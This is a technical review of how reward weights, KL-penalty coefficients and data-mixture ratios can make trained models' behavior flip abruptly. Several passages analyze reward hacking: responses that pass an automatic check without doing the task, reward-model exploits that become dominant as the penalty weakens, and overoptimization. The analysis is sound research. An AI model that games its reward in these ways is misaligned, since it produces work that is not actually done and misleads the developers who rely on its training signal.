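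In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) use the term "the scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right fixed weights will solve such a problem. They note an exception for extreme requirements, where one reward dominates and a policy trained on that reward alone comes close to the solution. They also trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit, with an algorithm adjusting the weight during training. Within a single run, the walker swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. The average over several runs looked stable, so a developer who saw only the average would have missed the swings.

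The result matters for the "reward hypothesis", Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of one reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) lists problems that impose requirements among the common challenges to it. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021), Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues study a wider class of goals that includes these problems, and prove that no reward that stays fixed over time can express this class.

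### Small models can bring the gaps back

The convexity theorem assumes that the system can carry out any mixture of policies. A neural network of limited size may not be able to, in which case its Pareto front can have non-convex stretches.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a simple linear network. The network performs k prediction tasks from the same inputs, using one shared layer of q units and separate output weights for each task. Each task's loss is its squared error. If q is at least k, every task can reach its lowest error at once, so there is no trade-off. If q is smaller, the tasks compete for space in the shared layer.

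Hu and colleagues analyze the two extremes, q = 1 and q = k − 1. With one unit, the network reduces its inputs to a single number, and each task's prediction is a positive or negative multiple of that number. Each pattern of signs gives a different surface of attainable errors, except that reversing all the signs gives the same surface, so there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ surfaces, or four for three tasks. The front can have a valley where surfaces meet. No weighted sum reaches an outcome in the valley, even if that outcome is Pareto-optimal and treats the tasks evenly.

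When q = 1, weighted sums cover the whole front if reversing the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions can leave no two tasks negatively correlated. Under mild assumptions about the front's shape, this condition is also necessary. When q = k − 1, a similar condition applies to the inverse of the matrix that measures how alike the tasks are.

The one-unit condition always holds for two tasks, because reversing one of them makes a negative correlation positive. For three, it fails when an odd number of pairs are negatively correlated, since reversing a task changes the sign of two pairs. As an illustration, if each correlation were independently as likely to be positive as negative, the condition would hold for half of all sets of three tasks, an eighth of sets of four and one in 64 sets of five. Hu and colleagues likewise find that for randomly drawn tasks, the probability that it holds falls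 exponentially as tasks are added. So this mechanism can't explain a flip between two objectives, but it could easily matter in a reward with five terms.

An experiment tested the result on three tasks from SARCOS, a robotics dataset, chosen because they violate the condition. With a one-unit network and 100,000 random weightings, the solutions clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, so they favored one or two tasks. A large area in the center remained empty. MGDA and MGDA-UB, two methods that combine the tasks' gradients differently, reached balanced solutions there.

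As a remedy, Hu and colleagues suggest training two networks and choosing between them at random for each input. The average errors then lie on a straight line between those of the two networks, which fills in the non-convex parts of the front. But the filled-in parts are flat, so the problem of ties returns, and a sweep of weights would still find only their ends.

The proof covers only linear networks at two extreme widths, with the same inputs for every task. It shows that limited capacity can create gaps, but not how often gaps occur in large nonlinear networks.

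### Why tuned weighted sums often do well anyway

Experiments with larger networks have often favored weighted sums. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as weighting the two losses. None of the five specialized methods they tested, including MGDA, beat the resulting trade-off curve. Results were similar with German in place of Chinese, and with Romanian, a well-chosen weighted sum beat all the specialized methods on test data.

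Xin and colleagues suspect that earlier papers reported advantages partly because they had tuned their weighted sums poorly. When they simulated coarse searches for a learning rate, the results varied six to seven times as much as they did across random seeds. The specialized methods also train more slowly, since computing a separate gradient for each task cut training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model four times as deep, trained with a plain weighted sum at about that slower speed, did better on both languages.

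Hu and colleagues dispute the explanation for these findings, not the findings themselves. Xin and colleagues cite a theorem that weights can reach the whole front, but it assumes convex losses, and even a two-layer linear network violates that assumption.

The experiments are also weaker evidence against hidden compromises than they first appear. In most runs, the specialized methods barely changed the tasks' weights during training, so they were in effect fixed weighted sums and would be unlikely to find a compromise that weighted sums miss. The sweep is more informative, because it traced a curve of compromises instead of jumping between two extremes.

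Translation models, however, are trained on log losses, not on rewards like those in the running example. If the correct label is always "full answer" in one task and always "refusal" in the other, a model that gives "full answer" a probability of p has losses of −log p and −log(1 − p). With weight w on the first task and 1 − w on the second, the weighted sum is lowest at p = w, so a weight of 0.3 gives a probability of 30%. With rewards instead of losses, the best p jumps from 0 to 1 at w = 0.5. The logarithm makes the loss curved, so each weight has its own optimum, while average reward is linear in p and leaves the edge flat. Smooth trade-offs in translation are therefore weak evidence that reward training will be smooth, unless something adds curvature to the reward, as a KL penalty does.

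## How does a KL penalty change a flip, and can sweeping its coefficient cause one?

With a KL penalty, a mixture's score is no longer a linear function of its share of full answers. The function is curved, so each reward weight has a single best mixture, which changes gradually as the weight varies. The change is steeper when the coefficient β is smaller, and at the small values common in recent training, a sweep of weights would still look like a flip. Lowering β while the reward weights stay fixed can also cause a flip, in which a response that the original model almost never gave suddenly becomes common.

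### The best policy under the penalty

As before, P and Q are a response's probabilities under the trained policy and the reference policy. If R(y) is the weighted sum of rewards for response y, training maximizes

Σ P(y)R(y) − β Σ P(y) log[P(y)/Q(y)]

where both sums run over all possible responses and log is the natural logarithm. Giving a little more probability to y raises the reward at a rate of R(y) and the penalty at a rate of β log[P(y)/Q(y)] + β. If the net gain were higher for one response than for another, moving probability from the second to the first would improve the score. At the best policy, the net gain must therefore be the same for every response, which gives

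P(y) = Q(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as a belief update, with the reference policy as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

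*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer derivation and notes that penalizing a language model at every token (a word or piece of a word) is equivalent to penalizing the whole response, as long as later tokens count as much as earlier ones. The formula therefore applies to whole responses, even though the model writes them one token at a time.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

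log[P(A)/P(B)] = log[Q(A)/Q(B)] + [R(A) − R(B)]/β

The left side is the log-odds of A against B. It is zero when the two are equally likely, and about 2.2 when A is nine times as likely as B.

### From a jump to a slope

Suppose the reference policy gives the full answer half the time and otherwise refuses. The reward is w for a full answer and 1 − w for a refusal, so the log-odds of a full answer are (2w − 1)/β. The table shows the resulting share of full answers. These numbers and the later ones for the running example are illustrative, not published results.

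| w | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 40.1% | 1.8% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 47.5% | 26.9% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 0.49 | 49.5% | 45.0% | 11.9% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | any share |
| 0.51 | 50.5% | 55.0% | 88.1% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.995% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 59.9% | 98.2% | almost 100% | 100% |

Moving w from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the share of full answers by 5 percentage points at β = 1, by 46 points at β = 0.1 and by almost 100 points at β = 0.01. The share goes from 10% to 90% over a range of weights about 2.2β wide. At β = 0.1 this range is 0.39 to 0.61, which a developer could easily find. At β = 0.001 it is 0.4989 to 0.5011, so a developer who tried weights 0.01 apart would get a mixture only at exactly 0.5.

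A large β removes the flip, but it also takes away most of the developer's control. At β = 1, moving w from 0 to 1 raises the share of full answers only from 27% to 73%.

The KL penalty's effect depends only on the ratio of the rewards to its coefficient, β. If a developer multiplies both rewards by 10, β has to be 10 times larger to have the same effect, so whether a coefficient of 0.01 is weak or strong depends on the scale of the rewards. The ratio is harder to track when training divides each group's rewards by their spread, as the method described earlier does. If the penalty isn't divided too, its effective strength differs from prompt to prompt.

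The penalty also breaks the tie at w = 0.5, where every mixture scores the same without it. The even mix becomes the unique best policy, but at β = 0.01 it scores only 0.5, against 0.493 for a policy that always refuses. In general, a policy's score falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from the best policy, so a weak penalty favors the exact mixture only slightly, and a noisy run could easily end elsewhere.

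Only the probability of each answer becomes gradual. As with the coin toss, every user still gets either a full answer or a refusal.

### The starting model moves the threshold

Few models begin with an even split. Suppose the reference policy gives the full answer 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. The log-odds start at log 9, about 2.2, and the two answers become equally likely at

w = 0.5 − (β/2) × log 9

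which is about 0.39 at β = 0.1 and 0.489 at β = 0.01. The curve from the table keeps its shape and moves toward lower weights. At w = 0.45 and β = 0.1, for example, the model gives full answers 77% of the time instead of 27%. At β = 1 the formula gives a negative number, so no weight makes refusals the more common answer.

Two developers could therefore use the same rewards, weights and β but find the flip in different places because they started from different models. The starting model matters less when β is smaller, because lowering β increases the reward term in the log-odds and leaves the reference term unchanged.

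The partial answer, now included again, scores 0.4 at every weight. If all three answers are equally likely under the reference policy, the partial answer's share is largest at w = 0.5. The table gives that share, along with two variations.

| Partial answer's scores | Its reference probability | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | 1/3 | 31% | 15.5% | 0.002% |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 80% | 78% | 60% | 0.02% |
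| (0.6, 0.6) | 1/3 | 36% | 58% | 99.99% |

In the first row, the weaker partial answer keeps some of its share at moderate β only because the KL penalty limits how far that share can fall. The share never rises above the one third it started with, so the penalty doesn't make this answer a good choice.

In the second row, the reference policy already favors partial answers, with full answers and refusals at 10% each. At β = 0.1, the partial answer is the most common one for weights between about 0.39 and 0.61, although no weight would select it without the penalty. At w = 0.5, it stops being the most common answer once β falls below about 0.05. A developer who wants an unsupported compromise could therefore train the model to give it before reinforcement learning and keep β fairly high. The better partial answer instead becomes more common as the penalty weakens.

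### How fast behavior moves with the weight

*SURF* gives a formula for the speed of this change. For a problem with a single situation, such as one prompt and a fixed list of possible responses, the speed at weight w is

(1/β) × √(w² + (1 − w)²) × Var(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are a response's two rewards and Var is the variance of their difference across the responses that the current best policy gives. Speed here means distance travelled along the trade-off curve per unit of weight.

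Raising w by a small amount δ adds δ(r₁ − r₂) to each response's combined reward, which adds δ(r₁ − r₂)/β to the logarithm of its probability before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Responses whose difference r₁ − r₂ is above average become more common, so the average difference rises by δ/β times the variance of the difference across responses.

*SURF* counts the KL penalty as part of both objectives, so the first objective rises at (1 − w)/β times the variance while the second falls at w/β times the variance. The square root comes from combining these two rates into a distance with Pythagoras' theorem. It only varies between 0.71 and 1, so the combined rate depends mostly on β and the variance.

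In the running example with two answers, r₁ − r₂ is 1 for the full answer and −1 for the refusal. If the policy gives full answers with probability p, the variance of r₁ − r₂ is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even mix and close to 0 when one answer dominates. At β = 0.1, the speed is about 7.1 at w = 0.5 and 0.54 at w = 0.3. At β = 0.01, it is about 71 at w = 0.5 and practically zero at w = 0.3. The share of full answers can't change by more than 100 percentage points, so a higher peak in speed must also be narrower. The same formula therefore produces both a long stretch of weights with almost no effect and a sudden change near the threshold.

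The partial answer slows a flip by lowering the variance, because its r₁ − r₂ is 0. If it makes up 60% of responses at w = 0.5, as in the second row of the last table, the variance falls to 0.4 and behavior changes less than half as fast as with two answers.

*SURF* also proves that the best policy changes continuously with the weight whenever β is above zero, for problems with finitely many states and actions in which the policy keeps visiting every state. In these problems, the best policy therefore can't jump under a KL penalty, but it can change steeply enough to count as a flip. *SURF* uses the formula to decide which weights to try, but its language-model test kept β at 0.05, so it doesn't check how β affects the speed at which the policy changes with the weight.

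### Why a weak penalty favors one kind of answer

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself often causes reinforcement learning's loss of variety, which people often blame on poor exploration or imperfect training. They show that with common settings the best policy concentrates on one kind of answer, so perfect optimization with unlimited computation would produce the same loss of variety.

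Their argument is based on the log-odds equation. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the one with the higher reward is more than 10⁴³ times as likely under the best policy. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this coefficient as commonly used, and *DeepSeek-R1* uses it in its first stage. In the running example, the rewards of the full answer and the refusal differ by 0.1 at w = 0.55.

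Under a KL penalty, the best policy can still give a response odds of one in 10⁴³, so low that it will never appear in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives every response some probability, provided the reference policy does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The two results are compatible because they follow from the same formula, and the proof rules out only a probability of exactly zero.

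When two responses earn equal rewards, the reward term vanishes and their probability ratio stays what it was under the reference policy, whatever β is. A model that starts with 90% full answers and 10% refusals therefore keeps that split at w = 0.5 for every β. GX-Chen and colleagues apply this to mathematics and code, where every correct answer usually earns 1, so lowering β doesn't make a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one.

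*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) applies this to reward hacking, where a response earns the reward without doing the task properly. If an automatic check gives hacked and correct answers the same reward, the best policy keeps their original ratio on each prompt at every β. The ratio pooled over many prompts can still change. For example, suppose the model solves an easy prompt 50% of the time and hacks it 5% of the time, and solves and hacks a hard prompt 1% of the time each. The pooled ratio is 0.12 hacked answers for every correct one. As β approaches zero, nearly every response passes the check, and the pooled ratio rises to 0.42 because the hard prompt makes up a larger share of the passing answers, while the ratio on each prompt stays the same.

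The direction of the KL divergence matters too. Unlike the usual penalty, a "forward" penalty averages log(Q/P) over the reference policy's responses, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that some implementations of GRPO, a popular training algorithm, may have estimated this version by accident. The best policy then has a different form:

P(y) = βQ(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The losing answer's share now shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. For the running example with two answers, moving w from 0.45 to 0.55 at β = 0.01 takes the share of full answers from 5% to 95%. The usual penalty takes it from 0.005% to 99.995%. The flip is still there, but the losing answer remains common enough for a developer to notice it in samples.

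GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, MARA, that changes the rewards. It sets a minimum score for a good answer, picks the good answer that is most likely under the reference policy, and adjusts the rewards of the other good answers so that the best policy gives all the good answers the same probability. They report that this improved both quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules. In the running example, with a minimum of 0.4, the best policy under MARA would give all three answers equal probability for any weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Just outside that range, either the full answer or the refusal would fall below the minimum, and MARA would no longer keep its probability equal to the others. With a small β, this would create new abrupt changes at 0.4 and 0.6.

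Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the collapse to the learning process. When training raises expected reward, the push an answer receives is its advantage over the average multiplied by its current probability. If two answers are equally good and one is twice as common, the common one gets twice the push and its lead grows. A KL penalty opposes this, but Sinha and colleagues argue that it needs careful tuning. Their account is compatible with the earlier account of the best policy under the penalty, because theirs describes what happens during training when the penalty is absent or too weak.

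### Sweeping β with the weights fixed

Changing β also changes a weight. Maximizing reward minus β times the divergence gives the same policy as maximizing a weighted sum with weight 1/(1 + β) on reward and β/(1 + β) on staying close to the reference policy. Sweeping β can therefore cause a flip for the same reasons sweeping w can.

According to the log-odds equation, a response with a higher reward but a lower reference probability overtakes its rival when β falls below Δr / ln(k), where Δr is the reward difference and k is how many times more likely the rival is under the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with two groups of good responses. One group earned a reward of 0.75 and was fairly likely at the start, while the other earned 1.0 and was about 6.7 times less likely. The formula gives a crossover at β ≈ 0.132. They ran the simulation with β at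 0.01, 0.1, 0.15, 0.5 and 0.75, and the preference switched between 0.15 and 0.1, as predicted.

They call this a flip in preference, but it isn't a flip in behavior as defined here, because the shares change gradually even though the ranking changes at one value of β. For just one response from each group, the log-odds equation gives the higher-reward response a share of 17% at β = 0.75, 44% at 0.15 and 65% at 0.1.

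The change is much sharper for a response that starts out extremely rare. Suppose its reference probability is one in a million and its reward is 1 higher than every other response's. The table is again an illustration.

| β | Share of the rare response |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.015% |
| 0.10 | 2.2% |
| 0.09 | 6.3% |
| 0.08 | 21% |
| 0.07 | 62% |
| 0.06 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

Reducing β from 1 to 0.2 makes no visible difference, but reducing it from 0.10 to 0.06 raises the response's probability from about 2% to about 95%. That second reduction raises reward's share of the total weight only from 0.91 to 0.94.

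The change is sharper when the response starts out rare. A rare response needs a larger reward term to catch up, and when that term is large, a small percentage change in β shifts the log-odds a lot. For a response that starts at a probability of one in a million, cutting β by about 27% raises its share from 10% to 90%. For one that starts at one in a hundred, the same rise requires a cut of about 65%.

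A response that exploits a mistake in a reward model could easily fit this description, because the original model almost never writes it and the reward model scores it far too highly. A developer who lowers β a little at a time might see no sign of the exploit in samples until β is close to the value at which it becomes the model's usual response.

A plot of reward against KL divergence, the usual way to present such sweeps, can hide the flip. The flip appears as a gap between points, and drawing a line through them covers the gap. In the example, the points for β = 0.10 and β = 0.06 have divergences of about 0.2 and 12.8, but the curve between them is smooth and almost straight. Its slope at each point equals β, so when the curve is this straight, a small change in β moves the optimum a long way, as on the straight fronts described earlier.

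### Reward errors with heavy tails

In the cases so far, the rare response takes over when β falls below some threshold. But if a reward model's errors can be large enough, no positive β protects the policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as a response's true value plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, some policies earn arbitrarily high measured reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, while their true value is no better than the original model's.

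A policy can raise its average reward with little KL penalty by giving extreme responses slightly more probability. Suppose the chance that a response's error exceeds t is 1/t². A policy could raise that chance to 10/t and leave everything else in proportion. Because each of those responses scores at least t, they add at least 10 to the average reward. The KL divergence is about 0.08 when t = 1,000 and about 0.00015 when t = 1,000,000. The gain stays at 10 or more while the penalty shrinks toward zero, so for any positive β, the gain exceeds the penalty once t is large enough. The formula for the best policy also fails, because Z is infinite.

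Errors with an exponential tail are a borderline case and do have a threshold. Suppose the chance of an error above t is exp(−t), and the penalty applies to the error alone. The average error under the best policy is then β/(β − 1), which is 2 at β = 2, 11 at β = 1.1 and 101 at β = 1.01. At β = 1 and below, it is infinite. Sweeping β in finer steps would not smooth out this abrupt change. This doesn't contradict *SURF*'s proof of continuity, which assumes finitely many responses. A real reward model has a highest possible score, so the average error would be very large instead of infinite.

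Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true value are independent, neither has a heavy tail, and the true value has no upper bound, then the true value under the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. They caution that independence probably doesn't hold in practice.

They also examined two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and had Starling score 16,000 responses from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, which has light tails, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that Starling overrated. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would have raised the divergence by about 13 and the average reward by less than 0.03, so exploiting those errors wasn't worthwhile. The experiments provide little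 evidence about other reward models, and they didn't involve training at different values of β.

### What measured sweeps show

The best-known measurements are from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then trained language models against the imitations. The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the imitation's score kept rising. They call this overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

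d × (a − c log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and c are fitted constants. In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

These curves are smooth, but they plot quality against divergence, and divergence can itself jump as β changes. Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient in one experiment and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so a penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warned that the result might be sensitive to other settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs. Nothing in the experiment suggests an abrupt change, but it wasn't designed to find one.

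*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's responses. Capping the reward had a similar effect. The direction of the change fits the theory, but we can't tell from two values ten times apart whether the change between them was gradual or abrupt.

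Brown and colleagues ran a fuller sweep in 2025, training a one-billion-parameter model to summarize posts and to answer users. They used the standard algorithm, PPO, and their own alternative, KLQ, at a range of coefficients. When they plotted final reward against divergence, the curves went up and down instead of rising steadily. They attributed this to noise, which is plausible because they couldn't do many repeated runs. They also smoothed the curves, which would hide a sudden jump as well as noise.

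Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability widely. A KL penalty with a uniform reference policy amounts to an entropy bonus, but an entropy bonus doesn't favor fluent text over nonsense. As the policy drifts, a KL penalty grows and pushes it back toward the reference, while an entropy bonus gives more reward to responses that have become unlikely.

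Çağatan and Akgün tried six entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5 on models of three sizes. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized at all six, even with very small learning rates. Every model size tested at the higher learning rate also overoptimized. With a smaller learning rate, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably, and it did about as well without an entropy bonus. Changing the coefficient within this range therefore had little effect compared with changing the learning rate. Training with a KL penalty remained stable at the higher learning rate, but they tested only one KL coefficient, 0.05.

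A follow-up experiment in the same paper comes closest to showing a threshold. Reversing the sign, so that training penalized entropy, made the smallest model stable at coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1. The constraint was too weak at 0.01, and the model stopped improving at 0.2 and above. The outcome changed between neighboring settings, but the settings were two to five times apart and each had a single run, so the experiment can't distinguish a sharp threshold from a fairly steep slope or from luck.

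Training methods with the same optimal policy can also produce different results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two ways of loosening the penalty in stages. One divided β by 2, then 3, and so on. The other kept β fixed but regularly replaced the reference policy with the latest trained model. If every stage reached its optimum, the two would produce the same policy, because each stage multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(R/β). In practice, lowering β worked better than keeping both β and the reference fixed, and resetting the reference worked better still.

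Divergence can also rise suddenly while β stays fixed. In *LLMZERO*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents adjust training settings for a 4-billion-parameter model. In one phase of training on chemistry problems, the KL term jumped 16-fold and responses grew from about 1,630 to 2,278 tokens, with no improvement on validation questions. The agents then made the penalty five times larger, and the validation score rose from 31.0% to 33.2%. They had changed several other settings just before the jump, so β can't be identified as the cause.

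None of these language-model studies shows a clear flip caused by a small change in the KL coefficient, but they would probably have missed one. In the one-in-a-million example, the share goes from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.086 to 0.062, a factor of about 1.4. Even the closest coefficients in the entropy experiments, 0.2 and 0.3, were a factor of 1.5 apart. To catch such a change, a developer would need to use finer steps in β and plot the frequency of particular behaviors against β, because a plot of average reward against divergence can look smooth whether or not a flip occurs.

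## Do the proportions of a training-data mixture cause flips too?

The proportions of a training-data mixture can cause flips too. In controlled experiments on pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, small models learned almost nothing from one dataset until its share of the mixture passed a threshold. In fine-tuning, where developers adapt a trained model with a much smaller set of examples, average behavior has mostly changed gradually as the mixture changed. But few of the fine-tuning experiments tested shares close enough together to detect a flip, and one found abrupt changes on individual questions that didn't show up in the average.

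### Why a mixing ratio is a weight

Language models learn by predicting the next token, and the loss on each token is −log of the probability the model gave it. If a developer draws a fraction r of the training examples from one dataset and the rest from another, the average loss is

rL₁ + (1 − r)L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are the average losses on the two datasets. The mixing ratio r is therefore a weight, with losses to minimize instead of rewards to maximize. It also determines how often a small dataset repeats, which an ordinary weight doesn't. In a typical run by Gu and colleagues with a ratio of 0.1, the model went through the smaller dataset about 100 times.

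As with the translation models, logarithmic losses are a reason to expect gradual change, because the loss-minimizing probability of a full answer rises in proportion to the share of full answers in the data. But if the tester always takes the model's most likely answer instead of sampling, the output flips from refusal to full answer when that share passes 50%.

This argument assumes that the model has room to represent the whole mixture. Small models trained on a lot of web text don't.

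### Biographies mixed with web text

Gu and colleagues generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed these with web text and trained models with the Pythia architecture, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence about a person and checked whether it completed the fact exactly. Random guessing scores 0.44%.

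The table gives the average accuracy over three runs for 70-million-parameter models, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies in the mixture.

| Biographies' share (r) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Increasing the share up to 0.25 barely raises accuracy. Above that, accuracy climbs steadily, so the table shows a kink rather than a jump. The change appears more abrupt in the 410-million-parameter models. With 1.28 million biographies, their accuracy was near zero at ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and about 80% at 0.4. But that sweep included only those four ratios, so it can't distinguish a jump from a steep climb between 0.3 and 0.4.

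Longer training barely helped at low ratios. At r = 0.2, the 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after training on 512 billion tokens, 16 times the usual amount, which included each biography about 3,000 times. The 410-million-parameter model also stayed near zero with four times the usual training.

At high ratios, halving the biographies' share roughly doubles the training needed to reach a given accuracy, as expected if only the number of repetitions mattered. Below a ratio of about 0.4, the training needed grows much faster. Gu and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the steps needed for 40% accuracy at ratios of 0.3 and above. On that curve, a ratio of 0.25 requires about 21 times as many steps as a ratio of 0.5, and the actual number at 0.25 was more than twice what the curve predicted.

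The steady climb in the table is therefore partly due to unfinished training. The model at r = 0.3 scored 7% after 32 billion tokens and reached 40% with more training, while the model at r = 0.2 did not improve. With enough training, the change would probably be steeper and fall between 0.2 and 0.3.

The same transition appears in the loss on unseen data, which is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the result either. The effect also extends beyond memorized facts. Gu and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned "slope" in a mathematics dataset with worked examples of finding the slope between two points, and again found a threshold in the ratio. At r = 0.4, the model had seen under 5% of the possible problems but solved 60% of those in the test, so it must have learned a procedure. The same pattern appeared when the task was to find the largest of 30 numbers.

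They also found the transition in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, though with only 1 or 2 billion training tokens and at most 20,000 biographies. Because of the cost, they didn't repeat most of the experiments with different random seeds.

### A small knapsack calculation

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. Capacity is limited, so the model with the lowest loss allocates each unit of capacity where it most reduces the weighted loss.

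Suppose a model can store 100 units of information. Storing all the biographies takes 4 units, and each unit lowers the loss on biographies by 1. Web text can use any amount of space, but each extra unit helps less. With m units, its loss is 10,000/m, so the hundredth unit lowers it by about 1. Training weights the biography loss by r and the web-text loss by 1 − r. The table is calculated from these invented numbers.

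| r | Value of a unit spent on biographies | Value of web text's hundredth unit | Units given to biographies | Share of biographies stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.98 | 50% |
| 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 3.92 | 98% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4 | 100% |

Below 0.5, even the least useful unit of web text is worth more than a unit of biographies, so the best model stores no biographies, although they would take up only 4% of its capacity. Just above 0.5, it stores nearly all of them.

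The general rule has two thresholds. Let p be how often each fact appears within the biography dataset, H the space needed to store all the facts, and g(m) the amount by which one more unit would lower the loss on web text that already has m units. The best model with capacity M learns no facts if

[r/(1 − r)] × p < g(M)

and learns all of them if

[r/(1 − r)] × p > g(M − H)

Between the thresholds, the model can learn some of the facts. The gap is narrow when the facts need little of the model's capacity, because g hardly changes between M − H and M. If the biographies in the example needed 40 units of capacity instead of 4, the change would stretch from r = 0.5 to about 0.74 and wouldn't look like a flip.

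This explanation works even if the front is convex. Gu and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable loss is a convex function of capacity, so a model that stores half the biographies is optimal for some ratio. But the front is almost straight near that model, so a developer would have to set the ratio to about 0.51 to get it.

Limited capacity doesn't always produce a threshold. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (Li, Gu and Zhang, 2026) starts from the same picture but gives every type of data diminishing returns, with a loss of the form C + A/mᵃ. The first bit of capacity then reduces each type's loss so much that every type gets some at any share above zero, and the loss changes smoothly with the mixture. A set of equally common facts doesn't have diminishing returns, because storing the first fact helps no more than storing the last. The formula also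 assumes that the shares vary only mildly, so it isn't a safe guide to what happens when a developer halves a small dataset's share.

Real datasets probably fall between these cases. Gu and colleagues point out that Wikipedia contains both simple facts and complex theories, which may have different thresholds. A model's average score on such a dataset could rise smoothly even if each fact had its own threshold.

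### The threshold falls as models grow

A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so its last unit of capacity is worth less there and rare facts can compete for it. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as 1/Mᵅ, the frequency a fact needs in the whole mixture is proportional to

1/M^(α + 1)

In the knapsack example, α is 1, and a model with half the capacity would start storing biographies at a ratio of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

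Gu and colleagues measured the exponent by dividing 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies and finding the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80%. They estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, and the measured exponent was 1.152. The predicted exponent implies that doubling the model's size should cut the required frequency by a factor of about 2.4, and in the experiment the factor was about 2.2.

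They also tested published models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on questions about facts in Wikidata. They used page views of the matching Wikipedia articles to approximate how common each fact was in training. Larger models knew more obscure facts, and the popularity threshold again roughly followed a power law, with a different exponent in each family. Page views are a loose approximation, but the results suggest that the pattern isn't limited to invented biographies.

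Increasing the model's size while keeping the ratio fixed can also cross the threshold. At ratios from 0.1 to 0.4, accuracy stayed near zero until the model reached a certain size and then quickly rose above 60%. A small model may therefore learn nothing at a ratio that works for a large one.

### Two ways to get over the threshold

Raising the biographies' share to r = 0.3 lowered the 410-million-parameter model's average score on five general tests by about two percentage points, and the model had still learned almost none of the biographies. Gu and colleagues therefore looked for ways to make each fact appear more often without changing the ratio.

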